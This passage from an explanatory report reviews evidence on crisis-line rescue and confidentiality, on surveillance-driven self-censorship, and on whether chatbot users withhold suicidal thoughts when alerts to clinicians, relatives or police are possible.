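Most callers at imminent risk cooperated. Gould and colleagues found that on 76% of the 491 calls, the caller agreed to at least one step, such as making a safety plan, accepting a follow-up call or letting a relative help. On 39%, the counselor judged that the danger had fallen enough by the end of the call that emergency services weren't needed. Counselors reported all of these figures themselves and may have overstated their success. The study also leaves out callers who hid their risk well enough that the counselor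 never judged it to be imminent.

Other research also suggests that calls help. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* reviews nine studies of phone lines in several countries, and all nine found less suicidal distress after calls. The review *Crisis Lines* reports that the improvement can last two or three weeks but considers the evidence weak overall. Part of the improvement may be regression to the mean, since people tend to call when they feel worst. In a study of 646 calls to the Veterans Crisis Line, 84% ended with the problem resolved or a referral, but *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* rates the study as being at high risk of bias.

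The benefit of crisis lines does not seem to depend mainly on rescue. When researchers followed up suicidal callers to eight centers in 2003 and 2004, 44 of them (nearly 12%) said without prompting that the call had stopped them from killing or harming themselves. Only two of the 44 had received emergency services, though rescued callers may have been harder to reach afterward.

Rescue can still be necessary, because a conversation can't help someone who has lost consciousness, and rescue may save exactly the people whom talking did not. Some may also be glad of it later. According to the policy paper, one focus group participant said that most people who receive rescue services feel grateful afterward, whether or not they wanted them at the time, though this was one person's impression of how others felt. Another participant gave more credit to "just being listened to" than to a 911 call.

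The paper also cites a 1977 study in which most involuntarily admitted patients described their hospital stay positively a year later. A later review judged the research on such stays mixed, and some patients found them punitive and damaging to their self-esteem. Hospital patients are also an imperfect comparison, because a rescue may not lead to admission.

Better evidence would require centers to learn what happened to people after the call. In *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities*, Baxter (2026) quotes Richard McKeon, who helped write the 2010 policy, as saying that 988 centers will need that information to keep improving.

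### What "confidential" means

To rescue someone without their consent, a crisis line has to locate them, and they may not want to be found. Critics and officials disagree about how 988 locates people and whether callers understand this before they speak.

The 2010 policy required every center to have caller ID or another way of identifying a caller's location during the call. Cell phones and internet calls often made this difficult, according to the policy. Counselors today can't track a caller's location themselves, according to the National Criminal Justice Association. But they can ask a 911 dispatcher to use geolocation services to look for the caller in what the federal agency overseeing 988 describes as "rare situations". A statement that 988 does not track callers can therefore be accurate, but someone who relies on it may still be surprised when the police arrive.

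Call routing adds to the confusion. As of March 2026, 988 generally used a caller's approximate location to choose a nearby center and planned to do the same for texts by April 2027, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024), a highly critical report, also distinguishes routing from location tracing. Routing determines which center answers, while tracing is an attempt to find the person. Someone who hears only that 988 "uses your location" could easily mistake routing for tracing.

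The word "confidential" causes similar problems. When Mad in America asked its 43 respondents what hotlines mean by "confidential and anonymous", 22 thought the line could not share their personal data with outsiders, and 19 thought the line could not or would not trace them. Only five mentioned exceptions, and they did not know what the exceptions were. In another article, Mad in America criticizes 988's promotions for still promising confidentiality. It also criticizes *Cosmopolitan* for telling readers they need not fear emergency services unless they are in the middle of an attempt. The network's definition of imminent risk is much broader.

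Callers who learn about the exceptions only when someone arrives may feel deceived. Mad in America describes callers who felt betrayed after unexpected visits from police or medical crews, and it disputes official assurances that such visits are rare. The callers' stories can't show how common the visits are, but they help explain why one bad experience might stop someone from confiding in anyone else.

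Clear rules about when a crisis line will intervene might reassure some callers, making them more open, and alarm others, making them less so. The evidence is thin, because only six of the 43 respondents felt safe with the support they had received. Five of them said this was partly because they were confident that the call was confidential and nobody would trace it. If they had called 988, learning the truth might have shaken that confidence. Three said it helped to be told honestly what would lead to an intervention.

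### Lines that wait for permission

Trans Lifeline contacts the authorities only if the caller asks, if there is a credible threat to someone else, or if child abuse laws require it. One of the most common questions its staff hear is "Are you going to call someone if I tell you how I'm feeling?" The organization says that many callers would not discuss even everyday matters without an assurance that it won't call the authorities, and that once they have it, they often share more difficult thoughts.

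This is plausible, and it comes from people who answer the calls. But the organization is defending its own policy and gives no figures for how much callers disclose. It also says little about the policy's downside for a caller who is dying and refuses help.

Samaritans, the best-known helpline in the UK, has traditionally also left the decision to call an ambulance largely to the caller, with some exceptions. One of the phone-line studies in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* looked at Samaritans and found that suicidal distress fell, as it did on the American lines. This suggests a line can help people without routinely overriding their wishes. But the nine studies measured distress, often in different ways, and not how much people held back, so they don't show whether Samaritans callers are more candid.

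None of these surveys and call studies compares how candid callers are on lines with different rules about calling the police. A simple comparison would be hard to interpret, because people who fear the police will tend to choose lines that don't call them. If Trans Lifeline's callers spoke more freely than 988's, the reason might be the line's policy on calling the police or the fact that everyone who answers is also trans. Comparing 988 centers that often send help with those that seldom do wouldn't settle the question either, because callers don't know which kind they have reached.

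The call records can't show how many callers hid that they were in danger. Counselors at the 38 centers judged 3.2% of calls to involve imminent risk. If they were right about those callers, the true share would be 4% if one in five people in that much danger hid it, and 6.4% if half did. The records would look the same in either case. Researchers already contact some callers weeks later, with their consent, to ask how they are, and could also ask what they had left out. But the people who most fear the line are probably the least likely to agree to another call.

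## Does knowing about surveillance make people censor themselves?

People who call a crisis line know that someone is listening. Online monitoring is easier to forget, because software or officials can look through what millions of people read, search for and post unnoticed. A great many people learned about this monitoring in June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). One program they described, PRISM, collected data from companies including Google, Microsoft and Facebook.

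The surveillance was already years old, so that month mainly changed what the public knew. Researchers could therefore look for a chilling effect, which is a drop in lawful speech, reading or searching because people fear being watched or punished.

### Reading about terrorism on Wikipedia

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose articles that matched terrorism-related keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "jihad", that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. Reading these articles is legal, but people might worry about how it looks.

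Interest in terrorism could have been changing anyway, so comparing average views before and after June 2013 would not be enough. Penney used an interrupted time series, which fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

views = β₀ + (β₁ × month) + (β₂ × after) + (β₃ × months since the event) + error

Here β₁ is the trend before the leaks, and "after" is 0 before the leaks and 1 from then on. The coefficient β₂ is the sudden jump or drop at the time of the leaks, and β₃ is the change in the trend. If views had just been falling steadily for a year, β₁ would capture the decline and β₂ would be close to zero.

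Views had been rising, then suddenly fell by about a third. Part of that figure comes from two months when fighting between Israel and Hamas sent huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas. Without that article, the drop was 24%, and views went from rising by about 41,000 a month to falling by about 26,000 a month.

Penney also examined articles that should not have worried anyone. The figures in brackets are corrected for the tendency of busy months to follow busy months, which can make chance swings look like real changes.

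| Wikipedia articles | Drop in views in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism, without "Hamas" | 24% |
| The 30 on terrorism that raised the most privacy concerns | 26% (25%) |
| 23 on domestic security, such as government agencies | 19% (7%) |
| 34 on infrastructure, such as bridges | 2% |
| The 26 most popular articles | 7% |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

Traffic to the whole site fell by 15% that month, so something unrelated to terrorism could explain more than half of the 24% drop. The comparison with domestic security articles, which probably attract similar readers, depends heavily on the method. The gap between the two groups is 7 percentage points without the correction and 18 with it. Penney also removed two security articles with extreme months. With those articles included, traffic to the security group fell by only about 3%. A real drop in reading about terrorism seems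 likely, but its size is very uncertain.

Another problem is that the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably led more people to read articles about terrorism that spring. That would make the trend line before June steeper and the drop afterward look larger. The comparison articles can't correct for this, because the bombing wouldn't have led more people to read about unrelated subjects such as bridges. Fading interest in the attack could also explain some of the later decline.

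Even a real drop would not show that people had stopped reading about the topic, because Penney could not tell whether they were reading the same information elsewhere (displacement).

### Searching for sensitive things on Google

Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, examined 282 Google search terms in the United States and ten of its trading partners during 2013. Some of the terms came from the same government list, which includes diseases as well as weapons. Others were Google's most popular searches of the year, and about 100 were terms that volunteers thought would be embarrassing. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term on several questions, including how likely it was to get them into trouble with the US government or with a close friend.

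Google publishes search volume as an index from 0 to 100, and the average term scored about 13. After the leaks, searches for terms with an above-average risk of getting the user in trouble with the government fell by about two points compared with other terms, which Marthews and Tucker describe as a drop of roughly 10%. The fall in the United States was 3.3 points. Two tweets about the research claimed that Americans had stopped searching for "forbidden words", which StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called a wild exaggeration of a "small but definite" change.

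Comparing terms within the same week removes anything that affects all searches equally, such as holidays. Marthews and Tucker also ran the analysis on 2012 data as if the leaks had happened that June and found no effect, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely. Controlling for the number of news stories about Snowden and the NSA did not change the result.

The Boston bombing could have distorted this study too, since the list included terms such as "pipe bomb" and "lockdown". But Marthews and Tucker repeated the analysis using only the five weeks on either side of the leaks, a period that began more than two weeks after the bombing. For each extra point on the five-point rating of government trouble, US searches fell by 2.0 index points in that period and 2.2 over the whole year. The bombing therefore can't easily explain the result, though some interest in it may have lingered into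 May.

Few people are likely to have switched to a more private search engine, because DuckDuckGo, the best known, had only 0.4% of Google's traffic at the end of 2013.

The embarrassing terms included "suicide", "cutting", "depression", "eating disorder" and "therapist". When asked about trouble with a friend, raters gave "cutting" 2.75 and "suicide" 2.68, higher than any other embarrassing term except "white power". If people generally avoid personal topics when they learn of surveillance, searches for such terms should have fallen. Searches for terms with a high risk of trouble with a friend fell by half a point outside the United States but did not fall noticeably within it.

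The US result is mildly reassuring, but it averages very different search terms, and Marthews and Tucker do not report mental health searches separately. When they used other ratings one at a time, such as how much people would want to keep a search secret, US searches for sensitive terms did fall. Those ratings overlap with the one for government trouble, so it is hard to tell which worry mattered. The NSA was also looking for terrorists, so someone searching for help with depression had little reason to think the leaks concerned them. By contrast, a chatbot that checks for suicide risk is meant to identify such people.

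### Did the effect last?

Penney's falling trend suggests that readers stayed away for more than a year. In contrast, *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* tracked US internet users from May 2013 to January 2014 and found that their interest in privacy rose only slightly and soon faded, although news coverage continued. The share of people searching for "privacy" on Bing rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the first week, compared with 1.5 points for searches about the royal baby on the day Prince George was born. Views of Wikipedia's article on privacy were back to normal by the second week.

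Use of Tor, which conceals a person's browsing, grew by up to 10% in the weeks after the leaks, or at most about 15,000 US users. The number of users quadrupled in September 2013, but the same study attributes that to criminals misusing the network.

These findings conflict with Penney's less than they seem to. Deciding not to look up car bombs takes no effort, unlike reading a privacy policy or installing special software, and people may not even remember doing it. But if most people had stopped thinking about surveillance by August, it is harder to believe that surveillance was still reducing their reading a year later.

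Surveys also give mixed results. The Pew Research Center (2015) found that 25% of Americans who had heard of the surveillance programs said they had changed how they used technology at least somewhat, and 17% had changed how they used search engines. In a 2013 survey by the writers' organization PEN, 28% of the members who responded said they had censored themselves (cited in Marthews and Tucker). Writers with strong views on surveillance may have been more likely to respond.

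Muslim Americans had more reason than most to expect attention from the authorities after September 11, 2001. Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* describes a 2007 survey in which 70.7% of them believed the government was monitoring Muslims' internet activities, yet 89.1% said they had not changed what they did online. They may have felt they had nothing to hide, or those who feared the government may have been reluctant to tell a stranger that they were avoiding its attention.

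In *How we browse* (2021), participants installed software that recorded the websites they visited. The researchers expected people to be most careful at the start, just after giving consent, but the amount of browsing did not change noticeably over the study. Only two of the 31 people who answered a survey afterward said they had behaved differently. The researchers had no record of browsing before the software was installed, so they could have missed a change that began on the first day and lasted throughout the study.

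More recent evidence suggests that reactions differ between groups. *How Do Terms of Service Influence Social Media User Dynamics* (2026) examined posts around a platform's change to its terms of service. Activity rose to about 140 posts a day in early November, then fell below its September and October level after the new terms took effect on November 15. Creators withdrew, while developers and scholars posted about as much as before. The paper presents this decline as lasting silence after a period of anxiety, but activity also tends to fall when an argument is over.

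### Fear of punishment or fear of standing out?

The traditional legal explanation of chilling effects is that people avoid lawful activities because the law is uncertain and they fear prosecution. Penney associates this explanation with the law professor Frederick Schauer. Daniel Solove, another legal scholar, gives more weight to other harms, such as embarrassing exposure or being labeled a deviant. On this view, people who feel watched conform to what they think others consider normal.

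Penney thinks Solove's explanation fits the Wikipedia results better, because there was no evidence that anyone had been punished for reading such articles. He also asked 415 internet users to rate the 48 topics from 1 to 5. On average, they rated the chance of getting into trouble if the government found out they had read about a topic at only 1.95. They rated the chance that they would avoid the topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online at 2.62.

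That is suggestive, but people can fear a punishment that rarely happens. Blanchard and Farber's therapy clients feared hospitalization even for mild suicidal thoughts. The US search data also fit Schauer's explanation better, because Americans searched less for terms that might cause trouble with the government but not for terms that might cause trouble with a friend.

In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff tested the role of other people's opinions in self-censorship. Her 255 participants saw a made-up Facebook post about US airstrikes against the Islamic State and said how willing they would be to respond to it publicly. Some had first read a reminder that the NSA monitors people's online activities. The reminder mainly affected people who considered such surveillance justified, who became less willing to speak when they thought most others disagreed with them.

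This looks more like conformity than fear of prosecution, because either opinion about the airstrikes is legal. But Stoycheff measured what people said they would do, and a political argument in front of friends is very different from a private conversation about wanting to die. In the earlier experiment with 555 undergraduates, a monitoring notice had no noticeable effect on reported suicidal ideation.

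A promise that a chatbot won't call the police may reassure users who fear punishment, but not those who are ashamed for anyone to read that they want to die.

How personal the monitoring feels may also matter. In *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017), Marthews and Tucker argue that mass surveillance has a meaningful effect, despite the common view that a driver will react to a police car at the roadside but not to a program that collects everyone's data. The police car is still a stronger sign that the authorities are interested in that particular driver. A chatbot company's published rules resemble the mass program, while ChatGPT's on-screen warning that it may contact someone is closer to the police car. The studies of the Snowden leaks may therefore underestimate how strongly users would react to such a warning.

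### How people post when researchers are reading

*Observer Effect in Social Media Use* (Saha, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) examined people who had no reason to fear punishment. They had agreed to let researchers collect their Facebook posts, so any change in their posting would be an observer effect, a change in behavior caused by knowing that someone is watching. The researchers obtained an average of 82 months of posts from before each person joined the study, when participants did not expect researchers to read them, and five months from afterward.

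The study had no comparison group, so the researchers used the older posts to forecast what people would have posted if they had never joined. One person's posts are too irregular for a reliable forecast, so they sorted the 572 participants into five groups with similar psychological traits and made a forecast for each group.

In the first two weeks, two groups posted 44% and 26% less often than forecast, then moved back toward normal. Two other groups posted more often than forecast, by 17% and 24% over the first 100 days. Knowing about the observers therefore didn't make every group quieter, and averaging all five groups would have hidden most of the change.

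Changes in what people wrote may matter more for detecting risk. Most participants used fewer first-person pronouns, which the researchers interpret as sharing less about themselves. One of the groups that posted more often, whom the researchers describe as withdrawn and prone to stress, used fewer words expressing positive and negative emotions, including anger and anxiety. A system looking for distress in their posts would have had less to detect, even though they were posting more.

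Saha and colleagues repeated the posting analysis with 150 random dates from before people joined, to check whether these changes were ordinary variation. They almost never found a significant change, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but something else could have changed around the time people joined. The final version of the paper, published in 2024, covers more than 300 participants and reports the same general pattern.

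The study did not measure suicidal thoughts, and nobody would call participants who sounded unhappy. Facebook posts also have an audience already, so a researcher is one more reader. Someone writing to a chatbot may think nobody else is reading, so learning otherwise could be a bigger shock. Saha (2025), in *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI*, warns that chatbot users who believe their words are being recorded may become guarded or stop using chatbots for personal matters. This is a prediction based on research like his Facebook study. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026), a study of shared chatbot accounts, cites earlier research on other technologies in which people found workarounds when they knew others were present.

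Saha suggests running chatbots on people's own devices, disconnected from the company's servers. Users could then be confident that nobody was reading their messages, but this would also prevent anyone from sending help.

### When the watcher wants to help

Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, describes chilling effects as occurring when laws, regulations or state surveillance deter people from lawful activities. NSA surveillance offered no individual benefit to the people it watched. Monitoring for suicide risk is supposed to benefit the person being monitored, and some people want it, including those in Ursula Whiteside's focus groups. That could make them less inclined to hide signs of risk, but only if they trust whoever receives the alert.

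On October 29, 2014, the UK helpline charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, a tool that scanned Twitter for phrases that might indicate distress, such as "tired of being alone". Any Twitter user could sign up to receive an email when someone they followed posted such a phrase. The person who posted it was not told and had not agreed to take part.

Samaritans wanted to help friends notice posts they might otherwise miss. But critics, many of whom had mental health problems, pointed out that a person's followers can include bullies and abusive former partners, who would learn when that person was most vulnerable. Some said they would make their accounts private or stop discussing their mental health on Twitter. Samaritans suspended the tool after nine days and later closed it permanently.

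The protest shows that some people object to well-intentioned monitoring, even of public posts. We can't infer from it how many people posted less, because the critics may have been unusually worried about privacy and the tool didn't last long enough for a proper study. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature avoids the main objection because users choose who receives the alert and see a warning first. The objection applies more to parent alerts, since a teenager may be afraid of the parent who receives them.

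Facebook's system attracted less resistance and lasted much longer. In 2017 the company began using software to find posts and live videos that suggested a risk of suicide. Trained reviewers checked these and could ask the emergency services to visit the person. Facebook said in November 2017 that it had worked with emergency services on more than 100 such visits in the previous month. A year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people in the past year. Facebook did not offer the system in the European Union, where privacy law is stricter.

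Some of those 3,500 people may be alive because of the visits. But the count doesn't show how many were in immediate danger, how many found the visit harmful, or how many other users kept quiet after reading about the system in the news. Facebook could have looked for a change in what people posted after the announcement, but like Penney, it would have had difficulty separating the effect of the news from everything else that happened that month.

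### Students who know their school is watching

Many US schools use software from companies such as Gaggle and GoGuardian to scan what students write or search for on school accounts and devices. When the software finds possible signs of self-harm or violence, it alerts school staff, and sometimes the police become involved.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, surveyed students about such monitoring in 2021. Of those surveyed, 58% agreed they did not share their true thoughts or ideas because they knew someone was monitoring what they did online, and 80% said they were more careful about what they searched for. Both shares are much higher than the 25% in Pew's survey of adults. Students may be more aware of the monitoring, and they know the people who see the alerts can punish them.

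The survey didn't ask whether students hid suicidal thoughts. A student who is "more careful" may only have stopped looking up games in class. It is easier for students to agree with a ready-made statement than to recall something specific they chose not to write, so the 58% may be too high. But if even a small part of this caution extends to mental health, schools could miss some of the students they most want to find.

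Alerts have helped in some cases. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 on a 16-year-old in Neosho, Missouri, who used her school laptop one night to tell a friend that she planned to kill herself. GoGuardian's software alerted a school counselor, who contacted the police. An officer woke the girl's mother, and they found that the girl had already begun an attempt and took her to a hospital. Her mother had not known that the school monitored what her daughter typed. If the girl had been thinking about the monitoring, she might have sent the message from her own phone, and the software would not have alerted the counselor.

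False alarms are common, however. The Associated Press found in 2025 that Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months in the Lawrence, Kansas, school district. School officials decided that almost two-thirds were not real problems, and more than 200 were false alarms about homework. Each false alarm can teach a student, and any friends who hear about it, that the software scans everything and often flags things by mistake.

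Monitoring can also have severe consequences for students. In a CDT survey published in 2022, 44% of teachers at schools that used monitoring software said they knew of students the police had contacted because of it. A student who hears of such a case may not distinguish between an alert about violence and one about suicide.

In 2023, researchers at RAND, a US research organization, reviewed the evidence on these systems and interviewed people who work with them. Some school staff said the software had identified students at risk of suicide they would otherwise have missed. RAND also described risks to privacy and fairness, and found very little research on how accurate the software is or whether it prevents suicides. Staff could not use the software to identify at-risk students who had learned to write nothing about it on a school laptop.

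School monitoring is a closer comparison for chatbots than NSA surveillance is, because both school monitoring and OpenAI's checks can lead to either help or punishment. A frightened user may not know which to expect. Unlike most chatbot users, students can't choose their school's software, but they usually have their own phones, so they may be able to move a conversation elsewhere just as easily.

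## What do chatbot users hold back, and why?

Some chatbot users write openly about suicide. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) analyzed donated chat histories. Among the conversations in which users revealed a lot about themselves, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. But people with something to hide were probably less likely to donate their chats, and a chat history can't show what someone decided not to type. To learn what users hold back, researchers have mostly asked them or changed users' beliefs about who was listening.

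### Does it matter whether a person is listening?

The idea that people confide in machines because machines don't judge them is much older than ChatGPT. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) cites a 1973 study in which people answered questions about suicidal thoughts more honestly on a computer than in a traditional assessment. Using a computer removes both the person in the room and the belief that someone is judging the answers. Gratch and colleagues designed an experiment to test the effect of the belief alone.

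Each participant sat alone and talked to a virtual human, an animated woman on a screen who asked about topics such as sleep, nodded and expressed sympathy. The researchers told some participants that software ran the character, and told the others that a colleague in another room was operating it and could see and hear them. A person controlled the character in some interviews and software controlled it in the rest, regardless of what the researchers had said.

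Participants who thought a person was watching reported more fear of being judged, averaging 18.6 compared with 16.5. They also seemed to try harder to make a good impression, though that difference was borderline. Who was really in control made no clear difference to either measure. The paper gives the effect on fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but its averages and standard errors imply only about 0.4.

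One participant complained about the people listening in: "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." However, the questionnaires measured how people felt, not how much they disclosed. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) cites another 2014 paper in which people also gave a virtual human more personal details when they thought it was automated.

Gratch and colleagues excluded around 60 of their 239 participants because those participants, when asked afterward, did not give the explanation they had heard at the start. The results therefore apply to people who believed what the researchers told them. If a similar share of chatbot users overlook or disbelieve a monitoring notice, its average effect will be smaller than in this experiment.

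The imaginary colleague was also watching live, whereas a company's reviewers usually read a flagged chat afterward, which may feel less intrusive. Gratch and colleagues describe a survey technique in which people seal their written answers in an envelope before handing it to the interviewer. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know somebody will eventually open the envelope.

Rapport, as well as privacy, may lead people to open up to a virtual human. Lucas and colleagues studied 24 National Guard members back from a year in Afghanistan, who answered the same questions about PTSD in three ways. They reported more symptoms to a virtual human than on the official form that goes into their military record, which fits the earlier Army findings. But they also reported more to it than on an anonymous questionnaire. The researchers think the difference was rapport, because the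 virtual human followed up on answers and responded with sympathy.

That would help explain why someone might tell a chatbot things they wouldn't put on a form. However, everyone completed the anonymous questionnaire before talking to the virtual human, so some may simply have become more comfortable with the subject by then. A second, larger study found a similar difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

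*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which 22 participants chatted with two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant named Sam. They wrote longer answers to Sam and found that conversation more comforting. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people open up to chatbots because they think no person is there.

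The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Sam asked about neutral subjects such as work and social life, where most people have little to hide. A longer answer may also just be more polite. The answers to Chatbot D12 were shorter but expressed stronger emotions. Most participants also suspected that both Sam and Chatbot D12 were chatbots, so the experiment mainly tested the effect of a human name.

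Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had 492 people exchange personal questions and answers by text. AI-written answers made people feel closer to their partner than human-written ones did, but only when the researchers told them the partner was human. People may therefore feel less close to something they know is a machine. But they may not tell it less, because closeness can also lead people to hide suicidal thoughts, as it did for the man in the German phone study who hid his from his husband.

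People's openness therefore doesn't seem to depend entirely on believing that no human is there. They may welcome a person who takes part in the conversation but dislike one who watches unseen. A reviewer who reads flagged chats is more like the unseen watcher, at least until someone offers help. This is only a plausible reading of the experiments, though, because none of them measured whether people disclosed suicidal thoughts.

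### Why people turn to AI instead of a person

Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 US adults who had experienced mental health problems in the past year and had used an AI chatbot for emotional support. Just over half had thought about suicide or wished to be dead that year. The researchers compiled the survey's list of reasons from those people gave in Reddit posts about using AI in distress.

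| Reason for turning to AI instead of a person | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Not wanting to burden or worry someone | 62.4% |
| Worry about judgment or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Having nobody they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Professional help was too expensive | 30.7% |
| Professional help was not available soon enough | 29.2% |
| Thinking the problem was not serious enough for professional help | 27.7% |
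| Fear of what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

Lack of treatment does not explain most of this, since 71.3% were in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both. Many had people they could have told. But reasons to do with other people may have looked more common because the list contained more of them than reasons to do with cost or access.

People could fear telling a professional for practical reasons that a promise of sympathetic treatment would not address. One participant worried that if a hospital admitted them, nobody would look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease.

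People with these reasons for using AI might become more guarded if they learned that a chatbot can alert someone. A person who uses AI to avoid worrying their sister has little reason to want the chatbot to message her. The one in five who feared telling a professional might become just as wary of a chatbot that could contact one. This is a guess, because Varadarajan and colleagues show why people choose AI over other people but did not measure whether anyone hides anything from AI.

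They did ask how a chatbot should respond to someone who says they are thinking of killing themselves and partly want to do it. Participants ranked six possible replies from best (1) to worst (6). Three of the replies kept the person talking or adapted to their situation. The other three offered crisis resources or a handoff to a human. For each participant, the researchers calculated

score = average rank of the three conversational replies − average rank of the three resource or handoff replies

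A lower rank is better, so a positive score means the participant preferred the replies offering resources or a handoff. Scores range from +3, for someone who put all three of those replies first, to −3, for someone who put them last.

The average was +1.30 among people who had not had suicidal thoughts in the past year and +0.54 among those who had. It was +0.07 among people with at least two signs of higher risk, such as suicidal thoughts and a stay in a psychiatric hospital. The people most likely to trigger an alert were therefore the least enthusiastic about this kind of response.

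A score of +0.07 is close to neutral, so it doesn't show that people at high risk generally reject help. People could also disagree strongly and still produce a near-neutral average. Across the whole sample, 21.8% ranked an immediate connection to a human first and 24.8% ranked it last, when random choices would put about 17% in each place. The score also combines a helpline number with a handoff, which is harder to ignore, and people at higher risk may dislike only one of these.

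Participants were imagining the situation, and someone in a real crisis might choose differently. Participants seemed to want a chatbot to notice when they were in danger. On a scale of importance from 1 to 5, they rated crisis detection 4.16 on average and openness about the limits of privacy 4.34. A user can want both without wanting the chatbot to contact anyone.

If such users stopped confiding in AI, some would have nobody else to tell. About 33 of the 202 said AI was their only support, and 70% of those had experienced suicidal thoughts in the past year. The survey couldn't show whether AI had replaced support from other people or whether they already lacked it. Chatbots may also have led some participants to seek help from people. Participants whose chatbots more often suggested talking to a friend, relative or peer were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted, but people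 who were already willing to reach out may have prompted that suggestion.

### Hiding a name or hiding a risk

For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), Kwesi, Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for mental health support. In the interviews, held in August and September 2024, ten said they withheld or disguised personal details, or took technical precautions to protect them.

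Most of the ten were trying to hide their identity rather than their feelings. One woman said she shared most of her thoughts as long as she removed anything that could identify her. Another left out real names and exact dates but felt free to describe her problems. These precautions made some people more open about their emotions. A chatbot could still detect signs of risk in such conversations, though the missing details might make it harder to send help.

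The interviews don't measure how often people hide suicidal thoughts from a chatbot. Kwesi and colleagues asked about privacy and security, and someone who had hidden a suicide plan from a chatbot might not have told an interviewer about it. Participants mainly worried that employers, insurers or hackers would see their chats. The interviews also took place before OpenAI's August 2025 statement on human review and police referrals, so participants had less reason to think about a company acting on what they wrote.

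The other 11 took no precautions. Seven of them saw possible harm but cared more about feeling better right away, and five thought trying to protect their data was pointless. Five hoped that their data would help other people. None of these groups seems likely to be deterred by a line in a privacy policy, and 13 of the 21 never read such policies.

Some people were open partly because they misunderstood privacy law. Seven of the 21 thought that laws like HIPAA, the US health privacy law, protected their chats as they would protect a conversation with a therapist. HIPAA usually does not cover general-purpose chatbots. Correcting this mistake could make those users more guarded. But people who expect their chats to be treated like therapy might be less surprised by an alert than people who expect complete secrecy, because a therapist can also break confidentiality when a patient is in danger.

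Larger surveys confirm that people share things with chatbots that they consider private. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users and found that 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. On average, respondents doubted that their own conversations would stay private. Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, so at least 29% (82 + 47 − 100) had done so and also called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive.

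Researchers often describe this as a gap between what people say about privacy and what they do, but users may simply think the conversations are worth the risk. "Health or wellness" also covers questions about running shoes and sleep, so the 47% could include many people who would never mention suicidal thoughts. The survey doesn't show what the people in that 47% left out.

Tran and colleagues also showed each person 30 short descriptions of someone sharing their ChatGPT conversations. They varied who received the chats, for example a hospital or a technology company, and why, for example to assess mental health or to personalize advertising. Neither the recipient nor the purpose detectably changed how acceptable people found the sharing. People did care whether they had consented, whether the chats were anonymous and whether someone had removed personal information.

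An alert to a relative can't be anonymous, because the relative has to know who is in danger. If people feel the same way about alerts, asking for consent in advance may do more to make alerts acceptable than explaining that they are meant to help. But the descriptions concerned data sharing in general, and people might be more forgiving if the aim were to save their lives.

*LLMs for health* (Beets, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) asked a representative sample of 1,388 Dutch adults to imagine consulting a chatbot about conditions such as anemia or an eating disorder. People who saw more risks in chatbots said they would be less willing to share personal information, and those who saw more benefits said they would be more willing. This fits the idea that people weigh risks against benefits before sharing information. But the study did not experimentally change how people saw the risks, so it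 can't show that a warning would make the same person share less.

### A chatbot with clinicians on call

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, October 2026) tested Sona, a well-being chatbot backed by a team of clinicians. Users knew that an honest answer could lead to a phone call. The researchers recruited two separate groups of US adults through websites that find research participants.

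Before asking about suicidal thoughts, the app told participants that a member of the clinical team would contact them if their answers raised safety concerns. They then completed a standard depression questionnaire, in which one item asks how often in the past two weeks they have had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Any answer other than "not at all" triggered an alert. The participant immediately saw crisis line details and a message saying that someone would be in touch, and a clinician first tried to reach them an average of 11 minutes later.

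The second group, in July 2026, had 650 participants with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. After each chat in this group ended, software also checked it for signs of suicidal thoughts.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the questionnaire | 624 | 650 |
| Reported suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm at the start | 81 (13%) | 133 (20.5%) |
| Triggered at least one alert | 81 | 172 |
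| Clinicians reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |

Across the two groups, 214 people reported such thoughts at the start, even though the app had just told them that a clinician might call. A visible notice therefore doesn't stop everyone from disclosing them. But every participant saw the notice, so nobody knows how many more would have reported these thoughts without it. Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that the notice may have led some people to underreport.

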